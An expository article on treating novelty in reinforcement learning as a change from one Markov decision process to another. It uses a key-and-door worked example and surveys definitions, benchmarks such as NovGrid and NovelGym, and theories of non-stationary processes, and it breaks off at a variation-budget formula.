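# Novelty in Sequential Decision Making as Change to a Markov Decision Process

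## What is a Markov decision process, and when does a change to one count as novelty?

In research on sequential decision making, novelty means a sudden change in an agent's environment that the agent could not foresee and has not met before. An agent is any system that chooses one action after another, such as a robot or a game-playing program. For example, a lock may now take a different key, or a floor may have become slippery. Researchers commonly describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of how the world responds to each action. The change can then be stated exactly as the replacement of one MDP, M, with another, M′.

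### The parts of the process

The standard account is in Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Time passes in steps. At each step the agent is in some state s and chooses an action a. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new state s′. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and the reward function R(s, a) gives the expected reward. Together with the set of states S, the set of actions A and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, they make up the process:

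M = (S, A, P, R, γ)

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns to each state one action, or a probability for each action. Acting on a policy produces a sequence of rewards, and their discounted sum is the return:

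G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the agent's expected return when it starts in s and follows π. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. In a standard MDP, there is always a deterministic policy with the highest value in every state, a result that the survey chapter *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) restates. The agent therefore never has to accept a lower value from one starting state to get a higher value from another.

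Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that discounting serves two purposes. It keeps the return finite when the interaction might never end, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours quick solutions by giving early rewards more weight than late ones. One can read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, so with γ = 0.9 it would last about ten steps on average.

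### A key, a door and a goal

An agent is in a small room with a locked door and two keys, one yellow and one blue. The keys are the same distance from the agent and the same distance from the door, but only the yellow key opens it. Just beyond the doorway is a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, every other step earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. No action has a random outcome. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar scene to illustrate its test environment, a grid world whose rules change partway through training.

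The shortest solution takes six actions.

| Step | Action | Value of the state before the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move to the yellow key | 0.590 |
| 2 | Pick it up | 0.656 |
| 3 | Move to the door | 0.729 |
| 4 | Open the door | 0.810 |
| 5 | Step into the doorway | 0.900 |
| 6 | Step onto the goal | 1.000 |

The values in the last column are calculated backwards from the goal. When nothing is random, the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, V(s) = r + γV(s′), which is a simple case of the Bellman equation. The final step earns 1, so the state where it begins is worth 1. The state before that is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and the start 0.9⁵, or about 0.590. The exponent is five because the reward after the first action isn't discounted, so the reward after the sixth is discounted five times. Murphy instead applies fifteen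 factors of γ to a reward that takes fifteen steps to reach, which here would give 0.9⁶, or about 0.531. That convention multiplies the value of every route to the goal by the same extra 0.9, so it doesn't change which route is better. Without discounting, a sixty-step route would be worth as much as the six-step one.

In this example, a state that recorded only the agent's position would violate the Markov condition, because the result of "open the door" would also depend on whether the agent had picked up a key earlier. A state that lists the agent's position, the keys it carries and whether the door is open satisfies the condition.

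A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. It represents each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action can work, and its effects, the changes the action makes. For "open the door", the preconditions are that the agent is standing at the door and holding the yellow key, and the effect is that the door is open.

### What the agent perceives

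So far the agent has been able to see the whole state. Murphy presents this as a special case of the partially observable MDP, in which the state is hidden and the agent receives only an observation of it. The observation function produces the observation from the state, and it may omit information or add noise. For example, an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it, through an imperfect sensor. An image of a door could then come from several locations, each of which requires a different action.

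An agent in this position must act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state given everything the agent has seen and done. If the agent knows the transition and observation functions, it can in principle use Bayes' rule to update its belief after every step, then choose the best action for that belief. This computation is intractable in general, so practical methods approximate it.

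An agent can observe the full state and still not know the rules. In the key-and-door room, the agent may see both keys, the door and its own position perfectly, but it cannot see which key fits. That fact is part of the transition function, and the agent can learn it only by trying a key in the lock. If the lock changes later, the agent can discover the change only by trying a key again, even though it still sees the full state.

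### Stationarity

Balloch's doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024), lists three assumptions behind the usual MDP: the agent observes the full state, the Markov condition holds, and the process is stationary, which means that the transition and reward functions stay the same over time. Policies can also be stationary. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the term for a policy that does not change over time. Such a policy can remain optimal in a stationary process, but it can suddenly fail if the process changes.

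Suppose the yellow key in the example stops working and the blue key now opens the door. An agent with the old optimal policy fetches the yellow key, walks to the door and tries to open it. The door stays shut, so the state is unchanged (at the door, yellow key in hand, door closed). In that state the policy is to open the door, so the agent keeps trying forever. The value of the start state under this policy has dropped from 0.590 to 0. The best available value is still 0.590 because the blue key is just as near, so the change has made what the agent learned out of date without making the task harder.

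Learning from experience does not fix this by itself, because value estimates are based on past returns. One simple method averages the returns that have followed each state, and the average converges on the true value as visits accumulate, provided that the policy and the process do not change. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 successful runs and then fails ten times after the lock changes, with each failed run cut off at a return of 0. Its estimate for the start state falls only from about 0.590 to 590.49 / 1,010, or about 0.585, although the true value under its policy is now zero. Methods that give more weight to recent experience react faster, but they also start from estimates learned in the old process.

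Balloch and colleagues find that learning methods throughout the field assume the process is equivalent in training and evaluation. They describe two ways a small change can do harm under this assumption. The learned policy may fail, as it does with the new lock. Or a simpler solution may appear that the agent may never discover, because the old policy still works and nothing prompts a search. For example, if the door no longer needed a key, the agent would keep fetching one. Balloch compares the first case to a commuter whose usual route now has a building site on it, and the second to a commuter who never learns that a slow junction on another road has become quick.

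### From M to M′

Changing the lock leaves the states, actions, reward and discount unchanged and alters only the entries in P for "open the door". With only the yellow key in hand, the door now stays closed with probability 1, and with the blue key it opens. In planning terms, one precondition of the action has changed. The result is a second process, M′. Balloch and colleagues define the injection of novelty as this kind of transformation from an original process M to a new one.

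How much such a definition covers depends on where the agent ends and the environment begins. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* assigns to the environment anything the agent cannot change at will, including a robot's motors and sensors and the computation of its rewards. Balloch and colleagues likewise assign everything except the agent's decision-making model to the environment. A bent wheel or a clouded camera therefore changes the process, just as a new lock does. The discount factor is harder to treat as a property of the environment, because practitioners often tune it to suit the solution method. Balloch and colleagues leave it out of the tuple for this reason.

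Much of the recent work on such changes goes back to SAIL-ON, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. In the announcement, *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), programme manager Ted Senator asked what a chess program would do if the rules changed in the middle of a game. DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), sought an accepted theory of novelty and noted that open-set classification, which deals with inputs from classes absent in training, did not extend to changes of environment, task or goal. The programme included both image and activity recognition and interactive tasks such as Monopoly and Minecraft, according to *Introduction to open-world AI* by Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025). Researchers on classification and researchers on decision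 making therefore worked on the same question.

Langley (2019) gave an early statement of the novelty problem for decision making in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in 2020. In this problem, an agent has an architecture and expertise that lets it perform acceptably in some range of environments. It then gets limited experience of an environment in which sudden, unannounced changes have made its performance worse. It must find when the changes occurred and what revised expertise would make its performance acceptable again. Langley's example is an underwater vehicle built for coastal work near the surface. In a new region, it encounters kelp that fouls its propellers, distorted sonar reflections and, near a volcanic vent, chemical reactions that degrade its batteries.

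The problem is limited to changes that are reasonably stable, so that there is something lasting to learn, and the agent has to revise its expertise before the world changes again. Langley also expects only some aspects of the environment to change (the paper sorts them into changes of space and time, structures, processes and constraints), and infers that an agent should repair what it knows instead of starting afresh. The lock example supports this, because the agent still knows how to move, how to pick things up and where the goal is, and is wrong only about one fact concerning the yellow key. Reinforcement learning, which finds a policy by trial and error, could in principle relearn the whole task, but Langley objects that it needs millions of runs, more than a vehicle at sea will be able to make. Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, restates the problem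 in nearly the same words.

Balloch more compactly defines a novelty as a "sudden, unanticipatable, previously unseen change in an interactive environment" that turns a source environment, or task, into a target one. This excludes a motor's loss of power over several months, which is not sudden, and a door locking every evening at six, which an agent could learn to anticipate. If the lock changed from yellow to blue and then back a week later, only the first change would be a novelty, because the agent would have seen the original process before.

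"Unanticipatable" is the hardest of these to satisfy in an experiment, because somebody has to write the change. Holder and colleagues observe that the people who evaluate an agent have often also designed it, so the novelties are not truly unanticipated. SAIL-ON therefore kept its evaluators and agent designers separate. Under this definition, whether a change counts as novelty depends on the agent's past experience as well as on M and M′. For example, the same new lock is a novelty to an agent trained only with yellow keys but a familiar variation to one trained with both.

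Langley's problem begins with a fall in performance, but Balloch's definition also covers changes that do no damage. Under Balloch's definition, a door that suddenly needs no key is a novelty even though the old policy gets as much reward as before. Langley also wants the agent to work out when the change happened, whereas Balloch holds that an agent can adapt without explicitly detecting or characterising the change. The broader definition is more useful for a general account because an agent that misses an improvement also falls short of the best it could do, although the narrower problem is more urgent for a vehicle about to lose its batteries.

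The definition could still be too broad. If any M′ may follow any M, then replacing a chess game with a motorway counts as novelty, even though everything the agent knows may be useless there. Balloch and colleagues rule this out by requiring a realistic transformation from M to M′. They use this requirement to distinguish novelty from transfer learning, the reuse of a trained model on another task, where the two tasks may be wholly unrelated. "Realistic" is a vague term, so deciding which changes qualify takes judgement.

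Research on exploration uses "novelty" in another sense. There, a novel state is one that the agent has rarely or never visited, in a process that has not changed. A common technique adds a bonus to the reward for such states, for instance β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits so far and β sets the size of the bonus, so that the agent tries more of the world before it settles on a policy. Balloch describes exploration in a stationary process as mainly diversifying the agent's samples. The first time the agent in the room picks up the blue key, it enters a novel state in this sense, though the rules have not changed. After the lock changes, the agent gets almost no bonus for standing at the door with the yellow key, because it has been in that state a thousand times, even though a familiar action there now has a new outcome.

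A rare event in an unchanged process is not a novelty either. Balloch and colleagues distinguish such events, which they call outliers, from novelties. Suppose the door had always jammed on one attempt in ten. A single jam would then be bad luck, and the agent should try again. Three jams in a row would have a probability of one in a thousand under the old process, and by then a new lock might be the better explanation. The agent never observes the change from M to M′ directly, only a run of outcomes that are more or less improbable under M.

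## Which parts of a decision process can change?

A new lock alters the transition function, but any other part of a decision process can also change. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that keep learning as their circumstances change, calls the set of affected parts the "scope", which can include the states, actions, rewards, transitions, observation function and possible observations. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) adds the discount factor. Both lists omit the starting-state distribution μ(s₀), which gives the probability that a run begins in each state, but *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) includes it as one of four parts that can vary between environments.

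### NovelGym's definition of a transformation

Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *NovelGym*, define changes formally for a grid world in which an agent gathers materials and crafts them into a pogo stick. The environment is

E = (G, ℰ, ℛ, S, A, τ, C)

G is the grid. ℰ is the set of entities, such as trees, tools, traders and other agents, each with a type and properties. ℛ is a set of recipes. For example, one recipe turns one platinum, one stick and two planks into a platinum axe, but only at the crafting table. S and A are the states and actions, τ is the transition function, and C gives the cost of each action in each state. A transformation is a function v: E → E′ that changes one or more of these elements in any of six ways.

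| Kind of change | Condition | Example | Part of the MDP affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | G ≠ G′ | The room gains a row of cells | States and transitions |
| Entities | ℰ ≠ ℰ′ | Fences surround the oak logs | States and starting states |
| Recipes | ℛ ≠ ℛ′ | The axe needs three planks | Transitions |
| Actions | A ≠ A′ | "Approach the chest" becomes available | Actions |
| Transitions | τ(s, a) ≠ τ′(s, a) for some s and a | Trading works only with one empty cell between agent and trader | Transitions |
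| Costs | C ≠ C′ | Breaking a tree costs 8 instead of 5 | Rewards |

The fences, chest and trader come from NovelGym, and the other three examples are hypothetical.

These kinds of change overlap. A new recipe changes the result of crafting, so it also changes τ. The chest is a new entity that comes with a new action, and collecting from it puts everything needed to craft a pogo stick in the agent's inventory. Goel and colleagues allow for such cases by counting one transformation applied after another as a transformation too.

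The list does not include sensors because NovelGym treats them as part of the agent. A clouded camera is therefore not a change from E to E′, but Balloch and colleagues would count it as one because they treat sensors as part of the environment.

### What each change does to a fixed policy

Suppose the agent keeps following its old policy π after the change.

The transition function has changed if P(s′ | s, a) ≠ P′(s′ | s, a) for some s, a and s′. For example, in *NovelGridworlds*, an earlier crafting environment by Goel, Tatiya and colleagues, a tree may start to yield two logs instead of one. The old policy still gives an action for every state, but some actions have new results. The policy's value can change only if following it leads the agent to one of those actions. If a second door that the agent never uses were unlocked, the old policy would earn the same reward as before, even if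 the new route were much shorter.

A reward change means that R(s, a) ≠ R′(s, a) for some s and a. In NovelGym, rewards take the form of costs. For instance, moving one cell costs 1 and breaking a tree costs 5. Suppose an agent needs a log and can either break the tree beside it or walk six cells to a loose log, at a cost of 6. Breaking the tree has the lower cost. If the cost of breaking a tree rises to 8, an agent with a fixed policy still breaks the tree, which now costs 2 more than walking. The sequence of states is the same as before, so an agent that no longer receives rewards or costs cannot detect the change.

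When the observation function changes, O(o | s) ≠ O′(o | s) for some state s and observation o. The world works as before, but the agent chooses its actions from what it perceives. Its probability of taking action a in state s is

Σₒ O(o | s) π(a | o)

so its behaviour can change even though π, P and R have not. Suppose a faulty camera swaps yellow and blue in the key-and-door room. The agent now picks up the blue key, which looks yellow, and the door stays shut. If the keys' positions vary at random between runs and nothing else in the room is yellow or blue, the agent cannot distinguish this fault from a new lock. In both cases the key that looks blue is the one that works.

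A change of starting states, μ(s₀) ≠ μ′(s₀), does not harm a policy that is optimal in every state, but learned policies rarely are. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, trained agents in a small cross-shaped world with the goal at its centre. Each of the four training runs started at the end of a different arm and had its own background colour, so along the best routes the colour alone predicted the right action. Agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, did nearly perfectly in training but were unreliable when they started from the same positions against a white background. A second group took up to eight random actions at the start of each training run, and did significantly better on white. The random actions took them to other arms under the same colour, which broke the link between colour and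 action.

The set of states may change, so that S ≠ S′. In NovelGridworlds, for example, an axe can appear in a world that previously had none. The policy π still covers every state the agent can meet if states only disappear, but it does not cover new states. An agent that stores π as a table has no row for a new state, and an agent whose input cannot represent axes will treat a room with an axe as the same room without one.

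*Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes expansion, contraction, partial change (some actions are removed and others added) and complete change of the action set (A ≠ A′). One example is a robot that learned to grasp with two fingers and then gains two more or loses one. After an expansion, the old policy π works as well as before but never uses the new actions. After a contraction, it may select an action that no longer exists. The agent can drop the missing actions and rescale the remaining probabilities, unless the missing actions had all the probability in that state. After a complete change, the old policy cannot guide the choice of action.

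The behaviour of other agents can also change while the physical rules stay fixed. NovelGym handles this by making the other entities' actions an input to the transition function. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* shows how to reduce such a process to an ordinary MDP for one agent, by averaging over what the others do:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_other(b | s) P_joint(s′ | s, a, b)

Here b is the other agent's action. If π_other changes, so does P. For example, suppose a second agent blocks the doorway at random on one step in ten, and then starts blocking it on six in ten. The old policy of trying again still works, but the chance of getting through on each attempt falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and the average number of attempts rises from 1.1 to 2.5.

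The time limit can also change. *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) includes a time bound in its description of an environment and counts a change to that bound as a variation of the task. A policy that needs six steps to reach its goal fails if runs now end after five.

### When M and M′ have different states or actions

Changing the set of states or actions can create a problem that other changes do not. A value function for M has no value for a state that exists only in M′, and a policy for M may call for actions that M′ lacks. In such cases, the old policy's performance in M′ is undefined until someone specifies how to apply it there.

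One remedy is to describe both processes with the same large sets of states and actions. "New" states are then states that were always in the set but never occurred. Balloch and colleagues make this assumption in NovGrid, where the number of actions and the shape of the observations stay fixed. Weltevrede and colleagues make the idea precise by calling a state reachable if some policy has a non-zero probability of encountering it during training. The old policy gives an action in every state, but training has not corrected its actions in previously unreachable states. Pan and colleagues object to using the union of all action sets, because the best policy for the union may not be best for any particular set and because the designer must know all the sets in advance. The second objection is serious for changes that nobody can anticipate, but less so for observations such as camera images,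 because a fixed grid of pixels can show objects that no one has thought of.

Alternatively, the agent's inputs and outputs can grow when something new appears. NovelGym includes a module that does this automatically. Its sensor measures the distance to each entity in eight directions, so a new entity adds eight numbers to the input. Each new action also adds an output. The agent keeps the weights it learned in the old process and continues training.

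When an action is added, its starting value affects whether the agent tries it. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) describes MORPHIN, an agent that keeps a table of estimated returns for each pair of state and action. When a new action appears, MORPHIN adds a row of zeros to the table. In the key-and-door room, the best old actions have estimates between 0.590 and 1, so an agent that always chose the highest estimate would never try the new action. MORPHIN avoids this by resetting its exploration rate, which makes it try actions at random again. If every step gave a negative reward instead, the old estimates would be negative and the new action would immediately have the highest estimate.

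Expanding an agent's inputs and outputs also reveals to the agent that something has changed. MORPHIN treats the arrival of a new action as a detected change, and NovelGym's module has to register a new entity before it can make room for it. Such an agent has less to discover than one that must notice on its own that a familiar key has stopped working.

A correspondence map avoids extra inputs by translating between the two processes. Let f assign to each new state the old state it most resembles, and let g assign to each old action its counterpart in the new process. The old policy then produces a new one:

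π′(s′) = g(π(f(s′)))

For instance, f could treat a sliding door as an ordinary one, and g could translate "push" into "slide". The quality of the maps limits how well the policy performs. A designer would have to know about the change to supply the maps, so research on action sets has concentrated on learning the maps.

### Action sets that grow during learning

*Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) studies problems such as recommending tutorial videos, where new videos keep arriving. New actions can be added before any run, and none are removed. The states, the rewards and the effects of existing actions stay the same. Every old policy therefore remains available, so the best achievable value cannot fall.

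The difficulty lies in how the agent stores its policy. The number of parameters often depends on the number of actions, so it is unclear what to do with them when an action arrives. Ignoring new actions would be simple, but the agent would lose whatever they offer. Chandak and colleagues instead assume that every action corresponds to a point e in a space that the agent cannot see, and that nearby points have similar effects:

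‖P(· | s, eᵢ) − P(· | s, eⱼ)‖₁ ≤ ρ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖₁

The constant ρ limits how fast the effects can vary across the space. Without an assumption like this, a new action could have any effect, and past experience would not help predict it.

The policy then has two parts. The first maps the state to a point in an estimated version of the space, and the second converts that point into an available action. When new actions arrive, only the second part needs new parameters. The agent can train this part without rewards by learning to predict which action caused each observed transition between states.

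Chandak and colleagues also bound how much an agent loses by having only some of the possible actions. Let V_all be the best value with every possible action and V_k the best value after k additions. Then

V_all(s₀) − V_k(s₀) ≤ γρε_k R_max / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward and ε_k measures the widest gap between neighbouring available actions. If additions can come from every part of the space, the gaps close and the loss tends to zero.

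The guarantee is weak early on. With γ = 0.9, the right-hand side equals 90ρε_k R_max. Rewards in this model depend only on the state, so two policies that start in the same state get the same first reward, and their values can differ by at most 18R_max. The bound is therefore informative only when ρε_k is below 0.2, which requires either a well-filled space or actions whose effects vary little.

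Pan and colleagues extend this approach to actions that disappear. Their agent first explores without rewards and learns to represent each action by the change in state it causes. The policy selects one of these representations, and a decoder turns it into an action. The decoder gains outputs for new actions, and the agent masks the outputs for missing ones. A penalty discourages changes to decoder parameters that mattered for earlier action sets. In three environments, the method outperformed other continual-learning methods when the action set expanded, contracted or did both. It relies on the assumption that actions in both the old and new sets keep the same effects and rewards, which would fail if the robot's remaining fingers also began to move differently.

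### One change, several labels

Whether a change belongs to the transitions, the states or the rewards depends on how we describe the process. With the state as described so far, the new lock is a change to the transition function. If we add a variable k to the state, for the colour of the key that fits, the rule becomes "the door opens if the agent holds a key of colour k". This rule is true in both processes, so the transition function is the same and only k differs. The change is then to the state set if M had no states with k = blue, or to the starting-state distribution if M had such states but every run began with k = yellow.

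Weltevrede and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a family of environments that differ in their dynamics or rewards, each fixed for the length of a run. If the agent's observations contain everything that affects the dynamics and rewards, the family is equivalent to one MDP in which the choice of environment affects only the starting state. Their example is a maze of four rooms whose doorways and goal vary between runs but are always visible in the image. The agent with the two keys, however, cannot see k, so for that agent the enlarged process is partially observable, with k as a hidden mode.

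Reward changes can be rewritten in the same way. Suppose the reward of 1 moves from one square to another. If the state records only the agent's position, R has changed. Add a variable g for the rewarded square, and a single reward function covers both cases:

R⁺((s, g), a) = 1 if action a takes the agent from s onto g, and 0 otherwise

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* does this for any change in rewards or transitions by adding the time t to the state. A reward r(s, a, t) becomes a fixed function of the enlarged state (s, t) and the action. The survey notes that the problem remains hard when t is unobserved and the changes are arbitrary, because the agent may need its entire history to work out which rewards and transitions currently apply.

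Some changes to the action set can also be represented in the state. Chandak and colleagues discuss earlier work in which a random subset of a fixed, finite list of actions is available at each step. Adding the current subset to the state gives an ordinary MDP. This fails for their problem because the list can keep growing, so the enlarged state set would keep changing too.

Published classifications differ on where to put a change in what actions do. NovelGridworlds includes a change that shuffles the effects of actions, so that "turn left" might move the agent forward. Goel and colleagues classify it as a change to the action set, although the agent has the same actions to choose from and, in MDP terms, only the transition function is different. Run and Ding have a separate category, "action semantics", that covers both which actions exist and what they do.

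A count of state changes and transition changes in a test environment means little without the description of the process used to classify them. Describing the same process differently changes neither what the agent can perceive nor how much reward it can earn. The most useful description is usually the one built into the agent before the change, because it determines whether the agent needs new inputs and outputs or only new estimates.

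### Whether a changed reward counts as novelty

Balloch and colleagues hold the agent's mission fixed in NovGrid. They accept that goals change in the real world, but leave such changes to continual and multitask learning. As they describe it, continual learning usually presents separate tasks with known boundaries and tests the agent on every task so far, whereas an agent facing novelty has to do well only in the current decision process. Many experiments also keep rewards fixed. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses a formalism in which rewards may vary, but keeps them fixed and varies physical properties such as gravity and friction. Keeping rewards fixed is practical because success means the same thing before and after the change.

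Other researchers include rewards among the parts that can change. Muhammad and colleagues list new goals and tasks as forms of novelty, NovelGym allows costs to change, and Run and Ding treat a change of reward or user preference as one kind of non-stationarity. Run and Ding consider such a change an especially clean test of adaptation, because behaviour that was optimal before it can become a misleading example afterwards.

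The case for including rewards is stronger. Moving a goal square changes the reward function, unless the state records the goal's position, in which case it changes the starting state. Excluding rewards would therefore make the same change count as a novelty under one description and not under another. NovGrid itself offers a change that moves the goal. Known task boundaries are a better reason to treat continual learning separately, but they concern whether the agent is warned of a change, and rewards can change without warning. Balloch's later definition of novelty as a sudden, unanticipatable and previously unseen change does not specify which component must change. By that definition, a delivery robot faces a novelty if its employer starts penalising noise without telling it, but not if it receives a new address, which is an ordinary new task.

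## How do theories of non-stationary decision processes treat change over time?

A change from M to M′ is one case of a decision process that varies with time. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a non-stationary MDP by letting the transition and reward functions depend on the time step t:

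M_t = (S, A, P_t, R_t, γ)

If the lock in the key-and-door room changes at step τ, then M_t = M before τ and M_t = M′ from τ onwards. The best policy may then depend on time as well as state. An agent should fetch the yellow key before τ and the blue key afterwards, so no policy that always takes the same action in a given state is best throughout.

### Why adding time to the state is not enough

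Adding t to the state, as described earlier, makes any such process stationary again. Lecarpentier and Rachelson note that this works well if the agent can restart and go through the same period many times. For example, if a door locks at step 50 of every run, the agent can learn to pass through it by step 49.

An agent that passes through time only once cannot do this. Each pair (s, t) occurs at most once, so the agent can try only one action there and never gets to use the result. With 10 states, 2 actions and 1,000 steps, the enlarged process has 20,000 combinations of state, time and action, and the agent samples 1,000 of them. Nothing in the definition connects P₅₀₀ with P₅₀₁, so these samples give no information about the other 19,000. Choi, Yeung and Zhang, in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, call learning impossible if the changes have no regularity.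 Theories of non-stationary processes therefore differ mainly in the regularity they assume.

### Bounded drift

Lecarpentier and Rachelson assume that the world changes slowly. They bound the rate of change with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how far a function can move per unit of time:

W₁(P_t(· | s, a), P_u(· | s, a)) ≤ L_p |t − u|

|r_t(s, a, s′) − r_u(s, a, s′)| ≤ L_r |t − u|

The constants L_p and L_r set the maximum rates of change. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. One motivating problem is a glider that plans a path through a changing atmosphere.

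The agent in this theory knows the current transition and reward functions but not how they will evolve. Lecarpentier and Rachelson call this current model a snapshot. Their planner prepares for the worst evolution that the constants allow, whereas an ordinary planner would treat the snapshot as permanent. If the snapshot is from time t₀, the transition function at a later time t could be anything within L_p(t − t₀) of it. Suppose L_p = 0.02 and a robot's step reaches its target cell with probability 0.9 and otherwise lands one cell to the side. Five steps later, the probability of success could be as low as 0.8. If the plan has the robot crossing a narrow bridge by then, the planner evaluates the crossing using 0.8.

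Risk-Averse Tree Search (RATS) builds a tree of possible futures down to a fixed depth. It takes the highest value among the available actions when the agent moves and the lowest value among the permitted models when the environment responds, much as a chess program assumes the opponent's best reply. The exact calculation is hard because the model at each step limits the model at the next. RATS instead compares each future model only with the snapshot, which allows some sequences that change too fast between neighbouring steps. It can therefore be more pessimistic than the assumption requires.

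Sudden changes also satisfy the Lipschitz condition in a finite process if the constant is large enough, but the method is then useless. Suppose any two different states are one unit apart. The new lock moves all the probability after "open the door" from one state to another in a single step, so L_p must be at least 1. But with L_p = 1, every transition function is possible one step from now, and no plan longer than one step guarantees any reward. A smaller constant would allow useful plans, but none would account for a new lock.

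### Hidden modes

Choi and colleagues allow abrupt changes, but only among a small number of MDPs, which they call modes. Their example is a lift controller in an office building, which might have morning-rush, evening-rush and quiet modes. The controller observes where people are calling the lift but not the current mode. The modes follow a Markov chain that the controller cannot influence.

This makes the whole system a partially observable MDP. The hidden state is the pair (m, s) of mode and state, and the observation is s alone. If X(m, n) is the probability of switching from mode m to mode n, then

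Pr(n, s′ | m, s, a) = X(m, n) P_m(s′ | s, a)

An agent could learn a hidden-mode MDP as a general partially observable MDP, but the hidden-mode model has fewer parameters to estimate. Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches on a traffic problem in which one lane of a road is closed and two traffic lights control access to the other. The problem has 8 states, 3 modes and 2 actions, which gives 8² × 3 × 2 + 3² = 393 parameters for the hidden-mode model and 3² × 8² × 2 = 1,152 for the general one. Their hidden-mode algorithm improved faster as data accumulated and took less computing time. It could also learn models with several hundred states, on which the general algorithm did not finish in a reasonable time.

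Knowing the modes lets an agent adapt quickly. In the earlier example of the door that jams on one attempt in ten, suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.01 to the lock having changed from yellow to blue since the last run. By Bayes' rule, that probability rises to 0.09 after the yellow key fails once, 0.50 after a second failure and 0.91 after a third, assuming the lock doesn't change again in the meantime. The agent can then switch to a policy it already has for the blue mode.

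This depends on blue being one of the listed modes. If the door opened with a lever instead, the agent would keep dividing its belief between yellow and blue, whatever it saw. Choi and colleagues assume that the number of modes is known, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes this as a limitation of the model.

Later models relax other parts of the assumption. The same survey describes a semi-Markov version, in which the process stays in each mode for a random length of time. According to *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023), the hidden variable in a hidden-parameter MDP can be continuous, so it could represent the friction of a floor. The paper also points out that most methods assume passive change, which the agent's actions do not influence. A lock that wears out because the agent keeps using it would violate this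 assumption.

A contextual MDP is more restrictive because a variable called the context selects the process at the start of a run, and the process then stays fixed until the run ends. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a toolkit for simulating non-stationary MDPs, treats contextual MDPs as the special case in which changes happen only between runs.

*Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the variant closest to a single novelty, in which the chain of modes never returns to one it has left. A change from M to M′ is such a chain with two modes and one switch. The agent may not be told when the mode changes.

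### Recent results on unknown modes

Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study an agent that faces one of several known models without knowing which. Such a set might arise when experts on an endangered bird disagree about how its population behaves. The true model stays fixed, and the aim is a policy whose value is as high as possible in whichever model is worst for it:

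max_π min_i V_i^π

Suppose the agent in the key-and-door room knows that the lock takes either the yellow or the blue key, and that it can carry both. If it always tries yellow first and goes back for blue when the door stays shut, it needs ten actions in the worse case, for a value of 0.9⁹, or 0.387. Collecting both keys first takes eight actions under either lock, for a value of 0.478. The agent does slightly better by choosing at random which key to try first and going back if it fails. The value is 0.590 if the first key works and 0.387 if it doesn't, so the expected value is 0.489 under either lock.

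Bovy and colleagues solve the problem by adding the model's index to the state and letting an adversary choose the agent's initial belief about that index. They also prove that one can rewrite any such set of models to differ only in transitions and rewards, or only in observations and rewards, without changing the best policies. The ambiguity between a new lock and a camera that swaps two colours is one case of this result.

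Amiri and Magnússon (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, drop the assumption that the agent knows the modes. The process can switch at every step according to a hidden Markov chain. They prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a table of estimated returns, still converges to the best values for an averaged process that weights each mode by how often it occurs in the long run. They illustrate the theory with a wireless network whose channel noise follows a hidden Markov chain.

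Averaging suits fast switching better than slow switching. If the lock chose yellow or blue at random before every attempt, either key would work half the time, and the agent should just keep trying. If the lock changed about once a year, the averaged process would be the same, but an agent with that policy could spend months trying a useless key. For a one-way change, the long-run average is simply M′. Knowing that the agent converges to the best policy for M′ would be useful, but we still would not know how long it takes.

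Amiri and Magnússon also prove that, in the worst case, no method can identify which of m modes is current more than 1/m of the time. In the case they construct, every mode has the same transition function and the agent's evidence does not include rewards. The result therefore doesn't rule out identifying modes that behave differently, as the two locks do.

### Variation budgets and dynamic regret

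A further approach leaves the form and timing of the changes open and limits only their total amount. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, define one budget for rewards and one for transitions over T steps:

B_r = Σₜ max_{s,a} |R_{t+1}(s, a) − R_t(s, a)|

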